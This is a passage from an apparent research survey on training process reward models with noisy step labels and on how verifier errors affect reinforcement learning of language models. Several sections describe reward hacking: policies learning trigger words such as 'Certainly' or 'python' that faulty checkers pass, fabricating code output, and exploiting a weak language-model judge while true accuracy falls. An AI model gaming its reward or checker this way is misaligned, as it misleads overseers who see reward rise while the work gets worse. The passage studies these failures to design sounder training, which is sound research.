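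They compared the labels with human ones on a test set from PRM800K. The completers and judges are all Qwen2.5 models:

| Completer | Agreement with human labels, before | After, 7B judge | F1 before | F1 after, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% | 69.3% | 0.671 | 0.729 |
| 7B-Instruct | 61.0% | 68.2% | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| 32B-Instruct | 63.1% | 66.7% | 0.549 | 0.680 |

The correction helped with every completer tested, but about 30% of the labels still disagreed with the human ones. Some of the gain may come from ordinary judging. The prompt instructs the judge to decide whether the step is correct, so the judge can reject a wrong step that it detects by itself.

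This correction can only change a pass to a rejection, so it can't fix the label of a correct step from which every rollout fails. It can also create new false negatives. When Xie and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM on the corrected labels, it located more errors on grade-school problems, but its approval rate for correct solutions fell from 89% to 76%.

### Letting the PRM revise its labels

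To deal with the remaining errors, the same researchers let the PRM overwrite labels it strongly disagrees with. They first train a PRM on the corrected labels and score every training step with it. Each label then changes according to the rule

new sₜ = rₜ if |rₜ − sₜ| > δ, and sₜ otherwise

A new PRM trains on the revised labels, and the cycle repeats. The process runs for three rounds, with δ at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so each round requires less disagreement than the last to change a label.

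With 128,000 solutions and a 7-billion-parameter PRM, average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with the raw Monte Carlo labels, 44.3 after the reflection correction and 57.4 after iterative training. Several of the published F1 values don't match the accuracies beside them, but recalculating from those accuracies gives about 31, 47 and 58, so F1 still improves at each stage.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues trained on data filtered for agreement, scores 73.5. Xie and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the amount of data, since the Qwen PRM learned from 1.5 million solutions, about twelve times as many as their own model. Their model's scores rose steadily with more data, but the Qwen PRM also benefited from a second labeler, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

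The main aim of iterative training was to restore correct steps from which the completer had failed to reach the right answer. But the 7-billion-parameter PRM's approval rate for correct solutions hardly changed, from 78.5% to 79.8% on MATH and from 61.2% to 60.5% on OlympiadBench. Nearly all the gain came from flawed solutions, where accuracy rose from 41.9% to 55.2% on MATH. A PRM can improve on flawed solutions by catching more wrong steps or by no longer flagging a correct step too early, so these figures don't show which kind of label error the training removed.

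### Choosing which solutions to learn from

Developers can also keep the labels unchanged and discard the solutions least likely to improve the model. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied PRMs for problems that combine text and images. Their dataset had 565,000 solutions with 16 rollouts per step, and the hard labels marked only 3.6% of steps as wrong.

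They looked for solutions that contain both right and wrong steps and whose passing steps have high success rates. A step that passes with one success in 16 attempts is a doubtful positive. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, there is an 88% chance that such a step's true rate is below 20%, compared with 0.3% for a step with eight successes.

Their score for a solution, the Balanced-Information Score, is

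BIS = (p(1 − p) + α) × R

where p is the share of its steps labeled right, R is the average success rate of those steps, and α is a small constant, set to 0.05. If three of five steps pass with an average success rate of 0.8, the score is (0.24 + 0.05) × 0.8 = 0.23. If they pass with one success in 16 each, it is 0.02. A solution with no wrong steps can score at most 0.05.

Training a PRM based on InternVL2.5-8B, a model that reads text and images, on the best-scoring 10% of solutions gave an F1 of 65.5, compared with 65.1 for the full dataset and 62.9 for a random 10%. A Qwen model needed the best 25% to match its full-data result. Both parts of the score mattered. With 25% of the data, ranking by R alone gave 62.8, slightly worse than choosing at random, and favoring solutions with both kinds of step gave 64.7.

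The method mostly removes doubtful positives and uninformative solutions. It can't detect a wrong step that the completer usually repairs, because such a step has a high success rate, which raises R.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, addresses the noise from small numbers of rollouts. Its model, BetaPRM, predicts the mean and concentration of a distribution over q. Training maximizes the probability of the observed number of successes, so two successes out of 16 are no longer treated as an exact target of 0.125. When choosing among 16 answers, BetaPRM beat an ordinary PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model, partly because the selection rule penalizes uncertain scores. But BetaPRM still estimates q, so a wrong step can still score well if the completer tends to repair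 mistakes.

### Training on harder mistakes

Fixed datasets contain only the mistakes that some model happened to make. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, instead train a second model, the generator, to write wrong steps that the PRM will pass. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B, and training alternates between them:

1. The generator takes a step from a reference solution and rewrites it.
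2. A program compares the rewritten step with the reference and labels it right or wrong.
3. The generator earns +1 if the step is wrong and the PRM passes it, 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM catches it, and −1 if the step is still right.
4. The PRM earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one.

Half of the PRM's training steps come from the reference solutions. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect older mistakes. The generator's mistakes became subtler with training. On a problem about a die, it first miscounted the odd faces. Later it computed two probabilities correctly but took a simple average instead of the weighted average the problem required.

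The researchers used the PRM to guide four larger models through five sets of mathematics problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best competing PRM, but the gains calculated from the individual scores in their table average about 2.3. The PRM still missed some kinds of mistake, such as applying a theorem whose conditions don't hold. The researchers suspect that the generator had trouble producing such mistakes, so the PRM rarely trained on them.

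These labels don't depend on a completer, but they require a worked solution to every problem and are only as accurate as the program that assigns them. The program checks, among other things, whether the algebra and numbers still match the reference, so it could mark a valid step wrong for taking another route. The generator would then be rewarded for the program's mistake rather than the PRM's, and the PRM would learn to reject the valid step.

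In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) get difficult negatives with less effort by using a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step, since it comes too early. Their loss, −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), compares a right and a wrong step that follow the same earlier steps, and trains the PRM only to score the right one higher. They argue that ordinary cross-entropy makes PRMs too lenient because most training steps are right. On PRMBench, a test of step judgments, one Qwen PRM passed 95% of right steps but also 69% of wrong ones, for a J of only 0.26. Their method lowered the false-positive rate to 47%.

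### Why better error detection hardly improved the answers

Xie and colleagues also used their PRMs to choose among eight solutions written by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The accuracies below are averages over four sets of problems:

| Method of choosing | ProcessBench F1 | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, raw Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| PRM, after reflection correction | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| PRM, after iterative training | 57.4 | 75.9% |
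| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 76.1% |
| Majority vote | – | 75.8% |
| One solution, most likely token each time | – | 72.7% |
| Perfect choice among the eight | – | 81.8% |

Cleaning the labels raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, but this only brought the PRM level with a majority vote, which needs no PRM. The Qwen PRM had a much higher F1 but was only another 0.2 points more accurate. The results also varied with the model that wrote the solutions. Compared with the vote, the cleaned PRM was 0.9 points less accurate with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points more accurate with a 7-billion-parameter one. With a 32-billion-parameter model, a single solution written without random sampling was right 77.9% of the time, which was more accurate than using any of the PRMs.

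Even a perfect choice among the eight solutions would have beaten the vote by only six points. A weaker solver leaves more room for improvement. When Ding and colleagues sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vote reached 53.2% and their PRM reached 57.2%, while a perfect choice would have reached 65.0%.

Choosing an answer is also a different skill from locating an error. A PRM that flags an error one step late gets no credit on ProcessBench, but the flag can still rule out the flawed solution in Best-of-8. Correctly marking down a flawed solution that reaches the right answer may lower the PRM's Best-of-8 score. Ding and colleagues therefore expect Monte Carlo labels to do relatively well on Best-of-8, since the labels are based on whether solutions end correctly. At the last step, there are no later steps that could repair an error, so the label depends only on whether the answer is right.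 Zhang and colleagues found that existing PRMs often give their lowest score to the final-answer step, which suggests that the scores reflect the outcome more than the process.

The two skills can diverge widely, as in the Llama comparison. EurusPRM-Stage2, trained on labels for whole solutions, has an F1 of only 31.3 but picked the right answer 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has an F1 of 73.5.

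Combining step scores into one solution score can also hide an error the PRM has detected. Xie and colleagues averaged the step scores in each solution. If one of ten step scores drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the average drops by only 0.08, and small differences in the other nine scores can outweigh that.

Finally, a PRM and a vote succeed on different problems. Let p be the share of candidate solutions that are right, and suppose the PRM passes all of these and a share α of the wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, as the number of candidates grows, the chance of choosing a right one approaches

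p / (p + (1 − p)α)

False positives thus limit accuracy however many candidates are sampled, whereas false negatives alone only increase the number of candidates needed. With α = 0.3 and eight candidates, the PRM chooses correctly 83% of the time on a problem with p = 0.6, while a vote does so 99% of the time if the wrong answers are all different. On a problem with p = 0.2, the PRM chooses correctly 45% of the time, while a vote does so less than 10% of the time if 60% of candidates share the same wrong answer. The two methods can therefore have nearly equal averages on a set containing both kinds of problem, which would be consistent with 75.9% against 75.8%.

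When Ding and colleagues weighted each solution's vote by its lowest step score, the accuracy of their process reward model trained on 197,000 solutions rose only from 70.1% to 70.2%.

### When the PRM has already learned the labeler's bias

Iterative training assumes that when the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is probably wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that few errors remain after reflection correction. Their comparison with human labels makes that doubtful, since labels from the completer they used for training still disagreed with the human ones 31% of the time, and the type of error matters even more than the amount.

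Consider 1,100 wrong steps, of which 100 begin with "Double-checking the arithmetic". The labeler passes 10% of the plain ones at random and 95% of those with the phrase. A PRM that has learned these labels gives the plain steps a score of 0.10 and the others 0.95. One round of revision with δ = 0.3 then has the following effect:

| Wrong steps | Labeled right | PRM score | Labels overwritten | Score after retraining |
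|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 plain | 100 | 0.10 | The 100 wrong labels | 0.01 |
| 100 with the phrase | 95 | 0.95 | The 5 correct labels | 0.998 |

On the plain steps, the revision works as intended, replacing the 100 mistaken passes with 0.10 and keeping the correct labels. On the steps with the phrase, it keeps the 95 mistaken passes, because the PRM also gives those steps high scores, and replaces the only five correct labels with 0.95.

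The share of wrong labels falls from 18% to 9%, so an audit of the overall error rate would show a clear improvement. But every remaining error involves the phrase, and no step containing it is labeled incorrect. A policy that learned to write the phrase would be even more likely to get a high score than before.

The same arithmetic applies to any group of steps that the PRM can't tell apart. If their score s is below δ, only the labels of 1 change, and the new average is s². If s is above 1 − δ, only the labels of 0 change, and the new average is 1 − (1 − s)². For scores in between, every label becomes s, so the average stays the same. The revision therefore makes extreme scores more extreme, whether or not they are correct. With Monte Carlo labels, it could push the scores of correct steps on hard problems toward 0.

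A real PRM can do better than this example because it starts from a language model that has already learned some mathematics. Its predictions can therefore differ from a biased label, especially early in training, before it has fitted the labels closely. This may be why iterative training raised F1 so much with the 7-billion-parameter model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained less overall, and its F1 on OlympiadBench fell from 22.8 to 21.4, as one would expect if a weaker model's predictions are less reliable on hard problems when they differ from the labels.

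One published example shows the value of having a separate judge correct the labels. A solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels scored that step 0.89. With the corrected labels, the score fell to 0.43, and three rounds of self-revision lowered it only to 0.36.

A small set of trusted labels can also supply independent evidence. *CleanRM* (2026), a method for training reward models on noisy feedback, uses a few clean labels to estimate both error rates for each item. It then corrects the loss to match the clean-label loss on average, provided the estimated rates are right. For step labels, the trusted sample would need enough steps of each suspect kind. A random sample of 55 wrong steps from the example would contain only about five with the phrase. The trusted sample would also have to include labels that the PRM left unchanged, since those contain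 95 of the 100 remaining errors.

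## When a model learns the labeler's mistakes

In the last example, the PRM kept passing wrong steps that contained "Double-checking the arithmetic" because it had learned when the labeler would pass them, which fit the labels better than judging the steps correctly. Training any model to match labels can teach it the labeler's mistakes if they are predictable. When the labels serve as rewards, a predictable mistake can do more damage, because the policy can learn to write whatever triggers it.

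### Imitation favors predicting the labeler

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, predicts what a plan will lead to and what a camera will show. Another part, the reporter, learns to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using training answers from people who watch the video. Some plans would tamper with the camera, and the predictor would have to represent the tampering to predict the video correctly, even if nobody watching could notice it.

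Two kinds of reporter could do well in training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's inferences into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers match wherever people judge correctly. Where people make a mistake, only the human simulator reproduces the mistake, which gives it the lower training loss.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set labeling mistakes aside, because the problem they study arises even when every label is correct. If people answer every training question correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, and nothing in the data favors the direct translator on harder questions. If people make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss.

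A PRM is a reporter in this sense, and it's possible to calculate how strongly the labels favor copying the labeler. Let s be the label on a step, v whether the step is truly right, and x everything the model can see. A truthful model that knows the labeler's two error rates predicts s from v alone, while a model of the labeler can use all of x. On average, the second model's log loss per label is lower by

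H(s | v) − H(s | v, x) = I(s; x | v)

where H is uncertainty. The difference is the amount that the item reveals about the label beyond whether the step is right. For random errors it is zero, however common they are, and for systematic errors it is positive.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are wrong. The labeler passes 40 of the wrong steps, all of which try to find three quarters of a number by dividing it by three, and makes no other mistakes. The truthful model's best prediction is that each wrong step has a 40% chance of passing. A model that has learned the labeler's rule predicts every label correctly, so it needs about 97 fewer bits to encode every 1,000 labels. If the rule takes 500 extra bits to describe, including it makes the total description shorter after roughly 5,000 labels. Neural networks don't count bits in this way, but the example shows why more data from the same labeler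 can make the problem worse.

The argument assumes that the model can detect the feature that misleads the labeler, that it has the capacity and training time to learn the pattern, and that training favors the solution with the lowest loss. It also matters which solution is simpler. Christiano and colleagues give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. People might recognize objects in the grid by how they move. A direct translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each object, whereas a human simulator needs only the rules people use to recognize it. As the patterns grow, the human simulator can become simpler. In other settings the truthful solution could be simpler, and training might then find it first.

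The argument comes from looking for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails, so it shows that imitation can produce a model of the labeler, but not how often this happens.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran a related experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small language model on a task, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. A larger model that perfectly copied the small one would do no better than it. They measured how much of the gap the larger model closed:

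performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels usually outperformed the weaker model. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, with an extra loss term that encouraged confident predictions even when they contradicted the label. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, plain fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. In some runs, the strong model's true accuracy peaked and then fell as it fitted the weak labels more closely.

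These results fit the argument, given its assumptions. The larger model had already learned a good deal about the tasks, so the correct answers were probably easier for it to learn than the supervisor's errors. If it then began to learn those errors too, that would explain the later fall in accuracy. An extra loss that favors the student's own confident predictions helps only if those predictions are right more often than the labels they contradict.

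Some of a weak model's errors are systematic, since it fails more on hard items, and others are close to random. We can't tell from the recovered gap alone which kind the student corrected. A cleaner experiment would use two supervisors with the same accuracy, one with random errors and one whose errors follow a simple rule. If the argument is right, students of the first would approach the ceiling with enough data, while students of the second would increasingly repeat its errors. The experiment would also have to score the labeled property itself, not just an answer that depends on it.

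### Random errors in a reward

When labels serve as rewards, GRPO converts the rewards r₁ … r_G for a group of answers to the same problem into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

With random errors, the gap between the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers is J. Subtracting the group mean removes the reward that both kinds of answer receive, so only this gap drives learning. Rad and colleagues use it to describe how p, the policy's probability of a wrong answer, changes during training:

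dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, p falls toward 0. When J is 0, the policy drifts without improving, and when J is negative, p rises toward 1. If σ stays the same, halving J halves the speed of learning, so random errors slow learning but don't change what the policy eventually learns.

This reasoning holds only if wording can't raise an answer's reward above what its correctness warrants. Random false positives meet this condition because they are equally likely on every wrong answer, so a policy can't learn to get more of them.

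### How a trigger spreads

Suppose the labeler passes wrong answers that contain a certain trigger. Let f be the share of the policy's answers with the trigger, and let Δ be the average reward of those answers minus the average reward of the rest. A simple model of reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e^(η × reward) at every update and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The odds of the trigger, f/(1 − f), are therefore multiplied by e^(ηΔ), and their logarithm rises by ηΔ. In continuous time,

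d/dt log(f / (1 − f)) = ηΔ

The left side equals (df/dt) / (f(1 − f)), so

df/dt = η × f(1 − f) × Δ

The speed at which the trigger spreads depends on f(1 − f), where f is the fraction of answers that contain it. It therefore spreads slowly while it is rare, fastest when half the answers contain it, and slowly again once nearly all do. Rad and colleagues get the same form for methods that penalize each update for moving far from the current policy. For a plain gradient step, f(1 − f) is squared, so rare triggers spread much more slowly.

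If a₁ is the accuracy of answers with the trigger, a₀ the accuracy of the rest, and π the chance that the trigger makes a wrong answer pass, then with an otherwise perfect labeler

Δ = a₁ + (1 − a₁)π − a₀

When the trigger always works, π is 1 and Δ is 1 − a₀. Δ is then positive unless every answer without the trigger is correct, even if every answer with it is wrong.

As an example, let the trigger start in 1% of answers and always work. Answers with it are right 5% of the time and other answers 40% of the time, and η is 0.1. Holding both accuracies fixed, Δ is 0.6 and the log-odds of the trigger rise by 0.06 per update:

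| Update | Answers with the trigger | Reward | True accuracy | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 41% | 40% | 2% | 0.98 |
| 40 | 10% | 46% | 37% | 15% | 0.85 |
| 77 | 51% | 70% | 22% | 62% | 0.38 |
| 120 | 93% | 96% | 7% | 96% | 0.04 |
| 153 | 99% | 99% | 5% | 99% | 0.01 |

In an audit before training, the labeler would look almost perfect. J never becomes negative, yet accuracy falls throughout. The rule that a positive J leads to learning doesn't apply here because it assumes random errors. After 40 updates, the reward has risen by five points and accuracy has fallen by about three, so someone watching only the reward would think training was going well.

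With the squared version and the same η, the trigger would take about 1,800 updates instead of 77 to reach half of the answers. Starting from 10%, it would take about 220 instead of 37. The trigger can't spread if the policy never writes it.

### Arithmetic with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues tested random and systematic checker errors in training on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so they could plant errors in the checker and still measure true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 updates, each using four answers to each of 64 new problems. They set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct checker.

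The planted errors included random ones and several systematic kinds. In some runs, the checker passed any answer that contained a chosen word. In others, it passed wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one, or rejected right answers that used a common marker for displayed formulas. After training, the researchers tested each model on 500 new problems. The table shows the share of single attempts that were correct:

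| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, FPR 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, FNR 20% | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
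| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen lost about three points with a random false positive rate of 50%, but 85 points with a single trigger word. OLMo lost more than 13 points when the checker randomly rejected half of its correct answers, though longer training might have recovered some of that loss.

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. But the policy can't get around a checker that rejects every answer in some subject area, so it has nothing to learn from there.

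The two trigger words had different effects because they led to different behavior. With "Certainly", Qwen put the word at the start of its answer and then mostly reasoned correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly all of them passed, so advantages fell to zero and learning stopped. The model mainly became less reliable, though it still solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after training with a correct checker. With "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the output because it couldn't run the code. In one example, it gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. It solved only 4.0% of the problems even with 16 attempts.

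To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger as the average advantage of the answers that contain it, calculated with the correct checker. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the others. They then ran about 60 more experiments on OLMo with three-word triggers that appeared in 5% to 15% of its answers before training. Four of them show the pattern:

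| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. Among those with a negative conditional advantage, common triggers led to collapse, while rare ones gradually disappeared. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. When it was "let me verify", the model stopped using the phrase and learned arithmetic almost as well as with a correct checker.

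The growth formula doesn't fully explain this last result. These triggers always earned the reward, so Δ was positive for all of them. But the formula assumes that only the trigger changes, while real training also strengthens other habits that lead to right answers. If answers with "let me verify" rarely show those habits, the phrase can become rarer even though it always earns the reward.

Because of these patterns, the initial error rate is a poor guide to how well training goes. When the checker passed near misses on only one side of the right answer, its initial false positive rate (FPR) was lower than when it passed them on both sides, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided error steadily pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. Passing wrong answers of a particular length did less damage, probably because the models had trouble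 controlling answer length precisely. In most of those runs, the FPR stayed below 30%.

The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the runs from three random starts, used two other training algorithms, or trained a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the starting model mattered, since an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training and therefore learned as if the checker had no errors.

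### When the trigger doesn't always pay

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" trigger less reliable. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell, then began to recover after about 100 updates. When it worked half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than normal.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the half-time result to a low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage depends only on whether answers are truly correct, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger works, while Δ does. If answers with "python" are almost always wrong, a₁ is near 0 and Δ is about π − a₀. With π at 0.5 and initial accuracy at 20%, Δ starts at 0.3, so the trigger has an advantage until the other answers are more than 50% accurate. With π at 0.8, they have to pass 80%, which gives the trigger much longer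 to spread. On this account, the result depends on whether the policy learns arithmetic before the trigger takes over.

Occasional use of a trusted checker has a similar effect. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with a correct one. When the faulty checker's errors had caused a plateau, using the correct checker for one update in ten let the model recover most of the lost performance, but later in training. When the faulty checker rewarded answers containing "python", using the correct one for one update in ten only slowed the collapse, while using it for one in two prevented it. If those answers are nearly always wrong, their average reward is about 0.9 under the first schedule and 0.5 under the second, much as with triggers that work 90% and 50% of the time.

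The trusted checker usually didn't remove the trigger. The model learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the false positive rate on the faulty checker's updates still rose to 1 in most cases. The faulty checker then gave every answer the same reward, so the model learned only from the trusted checker's updates. If a developer then stopped using the trusted checker, the faulty checker could no longer correct the model.

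### Evidence that policies tolerate errors

Other experiments found that policies tolerate a good deal of error. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped test results at random. They ran every setting five times, for 1,410 updates. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| FPR | FNR | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
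| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, hardly changed when it was 0, and almost completely failed when it was slightly negative. With an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, it made about 70% of the gain it made with correct rewards. The theory predicts that it would catch up with more training, but these runs were too short to show that.

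At the same J, false positives did more harm than false negatives. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When most answers are wrong, frequent false positives make the rewards vary more, so the division weakens the training signal. At 12.8% accuracy, the formula gives an initial signal about 2.3 times as strong when all the errors are false negatives as when they are all false positives.

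Training longer might not help if the method also penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J moves this point closer to the starting model, so even random errors reduce the final accuracy.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a group of answers. When they reversed up to 20% of groups, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the 0.890 reached without reversals. It stayed within about two points at 30% and fell substantially at 40%. With only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the true losses could be larger. At 20%, for example, the 95% interval runs from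 a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing a whole group is a mild form of error for GRPO because it changes the sign of every advantage but leaves their relative sizes the same. If the chance of reversal is e, an advantage A becomes (1 − e)A − eA = (1 − 2e)A on average, so it is multiplied by J = 1 − 2e. Reversing individual answers or tests can also scramble the order within a group. At a reversal rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 for whole groups, 0.864 for individual answers, and 0.854 for individual tests, compared with 0.900 without errors.

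Plesner and colleagues redrew these errors whenever a problem came up again, and they caution that their results don't establish robustness to persistent biases. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the reward from the judge kept rising. This looks like a policy exploiting its judge, but they ran each judge only once and didn't identify a trigger.

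### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Real test suites have persistent errors, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how such errors affect training. One set of models was trained with a Python benchmark's original tests, about three per problem, and another with a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Both used the same 250 problems. The main comparison used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with five runs of 400 updates for each set of tests.

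The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the larger test sets did. Zhang used the larger test sets to score the models on unseen problems. Models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained with the larger sets, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower. About half of the extra passes under the original tests went to programs with real bugs. Many of the others occurred because the larger test sets can reject acceptable code.

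These false positives are systematic, but their share of the rewarded programs stayed about the same over 400 updates. There was also no detectable growth in runs of 800 updates with two other models, though one of those comparisons could have missed a moderate increase. The untrained models already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong program.

The growth formula suggests why. A buggy program that passes the tests for one problem gets the same reward as a correct program, so it has no advantage. The bug is also reinforced only when that problem comes up, and it probably won't help on the next one. The word "Certainly" works on every problem, so every update can reinforce it. A larger model, or one trained for much longer, might still find a shortcut that works across many weak test suites, such as handling only the simplest inputs. Zhang trained models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters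 and makes no claim about larger ones.

### How the findings fit together

Most of these results agree once we account for the type of error. Gupta and Joshi reach this conclusion in their survey of work published up to September 2026. In the studies they compare, random errors mostly slow learning, false positives that the policy can trigger lead to a plateau or collapse, and systematic errors that the policy can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect.

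*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and another paper that calls noisy data "destructive" appear to conflict, but they tested different kinds of error. The first used random flips. The second used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, which reward the model for mistakes it already tends to make. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Methods that correct for known random error rates failed on these errors, even when the researchers supplied the true rates.

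The survey also describes policies that found triggers nobody had planted. With one language-model judge, 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. These cases make the "python" result harder to dismiss as a product of an artificial checker.

J also fails to predict some results with random errors. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, although rewards with a J of 0 should teach it nothing. Researchers disagree about the reason. The training method may have strengthened habits the model already had, or the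 model may have seen the test problems before.

Qwen models are therefore a questionable basis for general conclusions about tolerance, yet by Gupta and Joshi's count, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use them. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and several of the main results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. There is strong evidence that triggers can cause collapse, but much less evidence about how often ordinary labelers have triggers that a policy will find.

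### From final answers to steps

Most of the evidence on rewards concerns final answers or whole programs. The imitation argument applies directly to steps, since a PRM trains on step labels. The results on random rewards apply to steps only if a labeler's errors don't depend on what the policy writes.

If a labeler's error rates depend only on the problem, the policy still learns in the right direction wherever J is positive. The labeler may be less reliable on hard problems, but all the answers in a GRPO group face the same error rates, so the signal on each problem scales with that problem's own J. With step labels, the error rates often depend on the trace as well. Monte Carlo labels, for instance, depend on how many steps remain, which the policy can change by splitting or merging steps. The labeler may also judge the third step of two traces differently, being more lenient after one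 route than after another.

Errors also accumulate over a trace. Suppose a trace earns a reward only if all n steps pass, and the labeler's errors are random and independent. A fully correct trace passes with probability (1 − FNR)ⁿ, and a trace with one wrong step passes with probability FPR × (1 − FNR)ⁿ⁻¹. The gap between them is

J × (1 − FNR)ⁿ⁻¹

With an FPR of 0.2, an FNR of 0.1 and eight steps, this is 0.7 × 0.48, or about 0.33. Learning would be slower than one would expect from the single-step J of 0.7. Rewarding each step separately avoids this reduction, but then the policy can get more reward by writing extra steps unless the reward accounts for the number of steps.

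A long trace also gives the policy more chances to find a trigger. If a phrase appears in 1% of steps, about 8% of eight-step traces contain it. If a PRM supplies the rewards, its errors add triggers to those of the original labeler.

The trusted checker would also have to judge steps, since a model can reach a right answer after a wrong step. For most reasoning in ordinary language, trusted step labels have to come from careful human review, which is expensive even if only one update in ten uses them.

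Researchers could test step rewards directly on the computer-generated arithmetic problems described earlier, where a program can check every step. They could plant random errors in the step checker in some runs and a trigger phrase in others, then track the shares of valid steps and right answers. If the final-answer results also hold for step rewards, random errors should mainly slow the improvement in valid steps, while a common trigger should stop or reverse it.

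## What happens when models are trained to maximize step scores

A PRM scores each step of a trace, and developers combine these scores with a formula to determine how strongly training reinforces the whole trace or each part of it. The formula matters a great deal because the policy controls the number of steps as well as their content.

### Adding, averaging or taking the minimum

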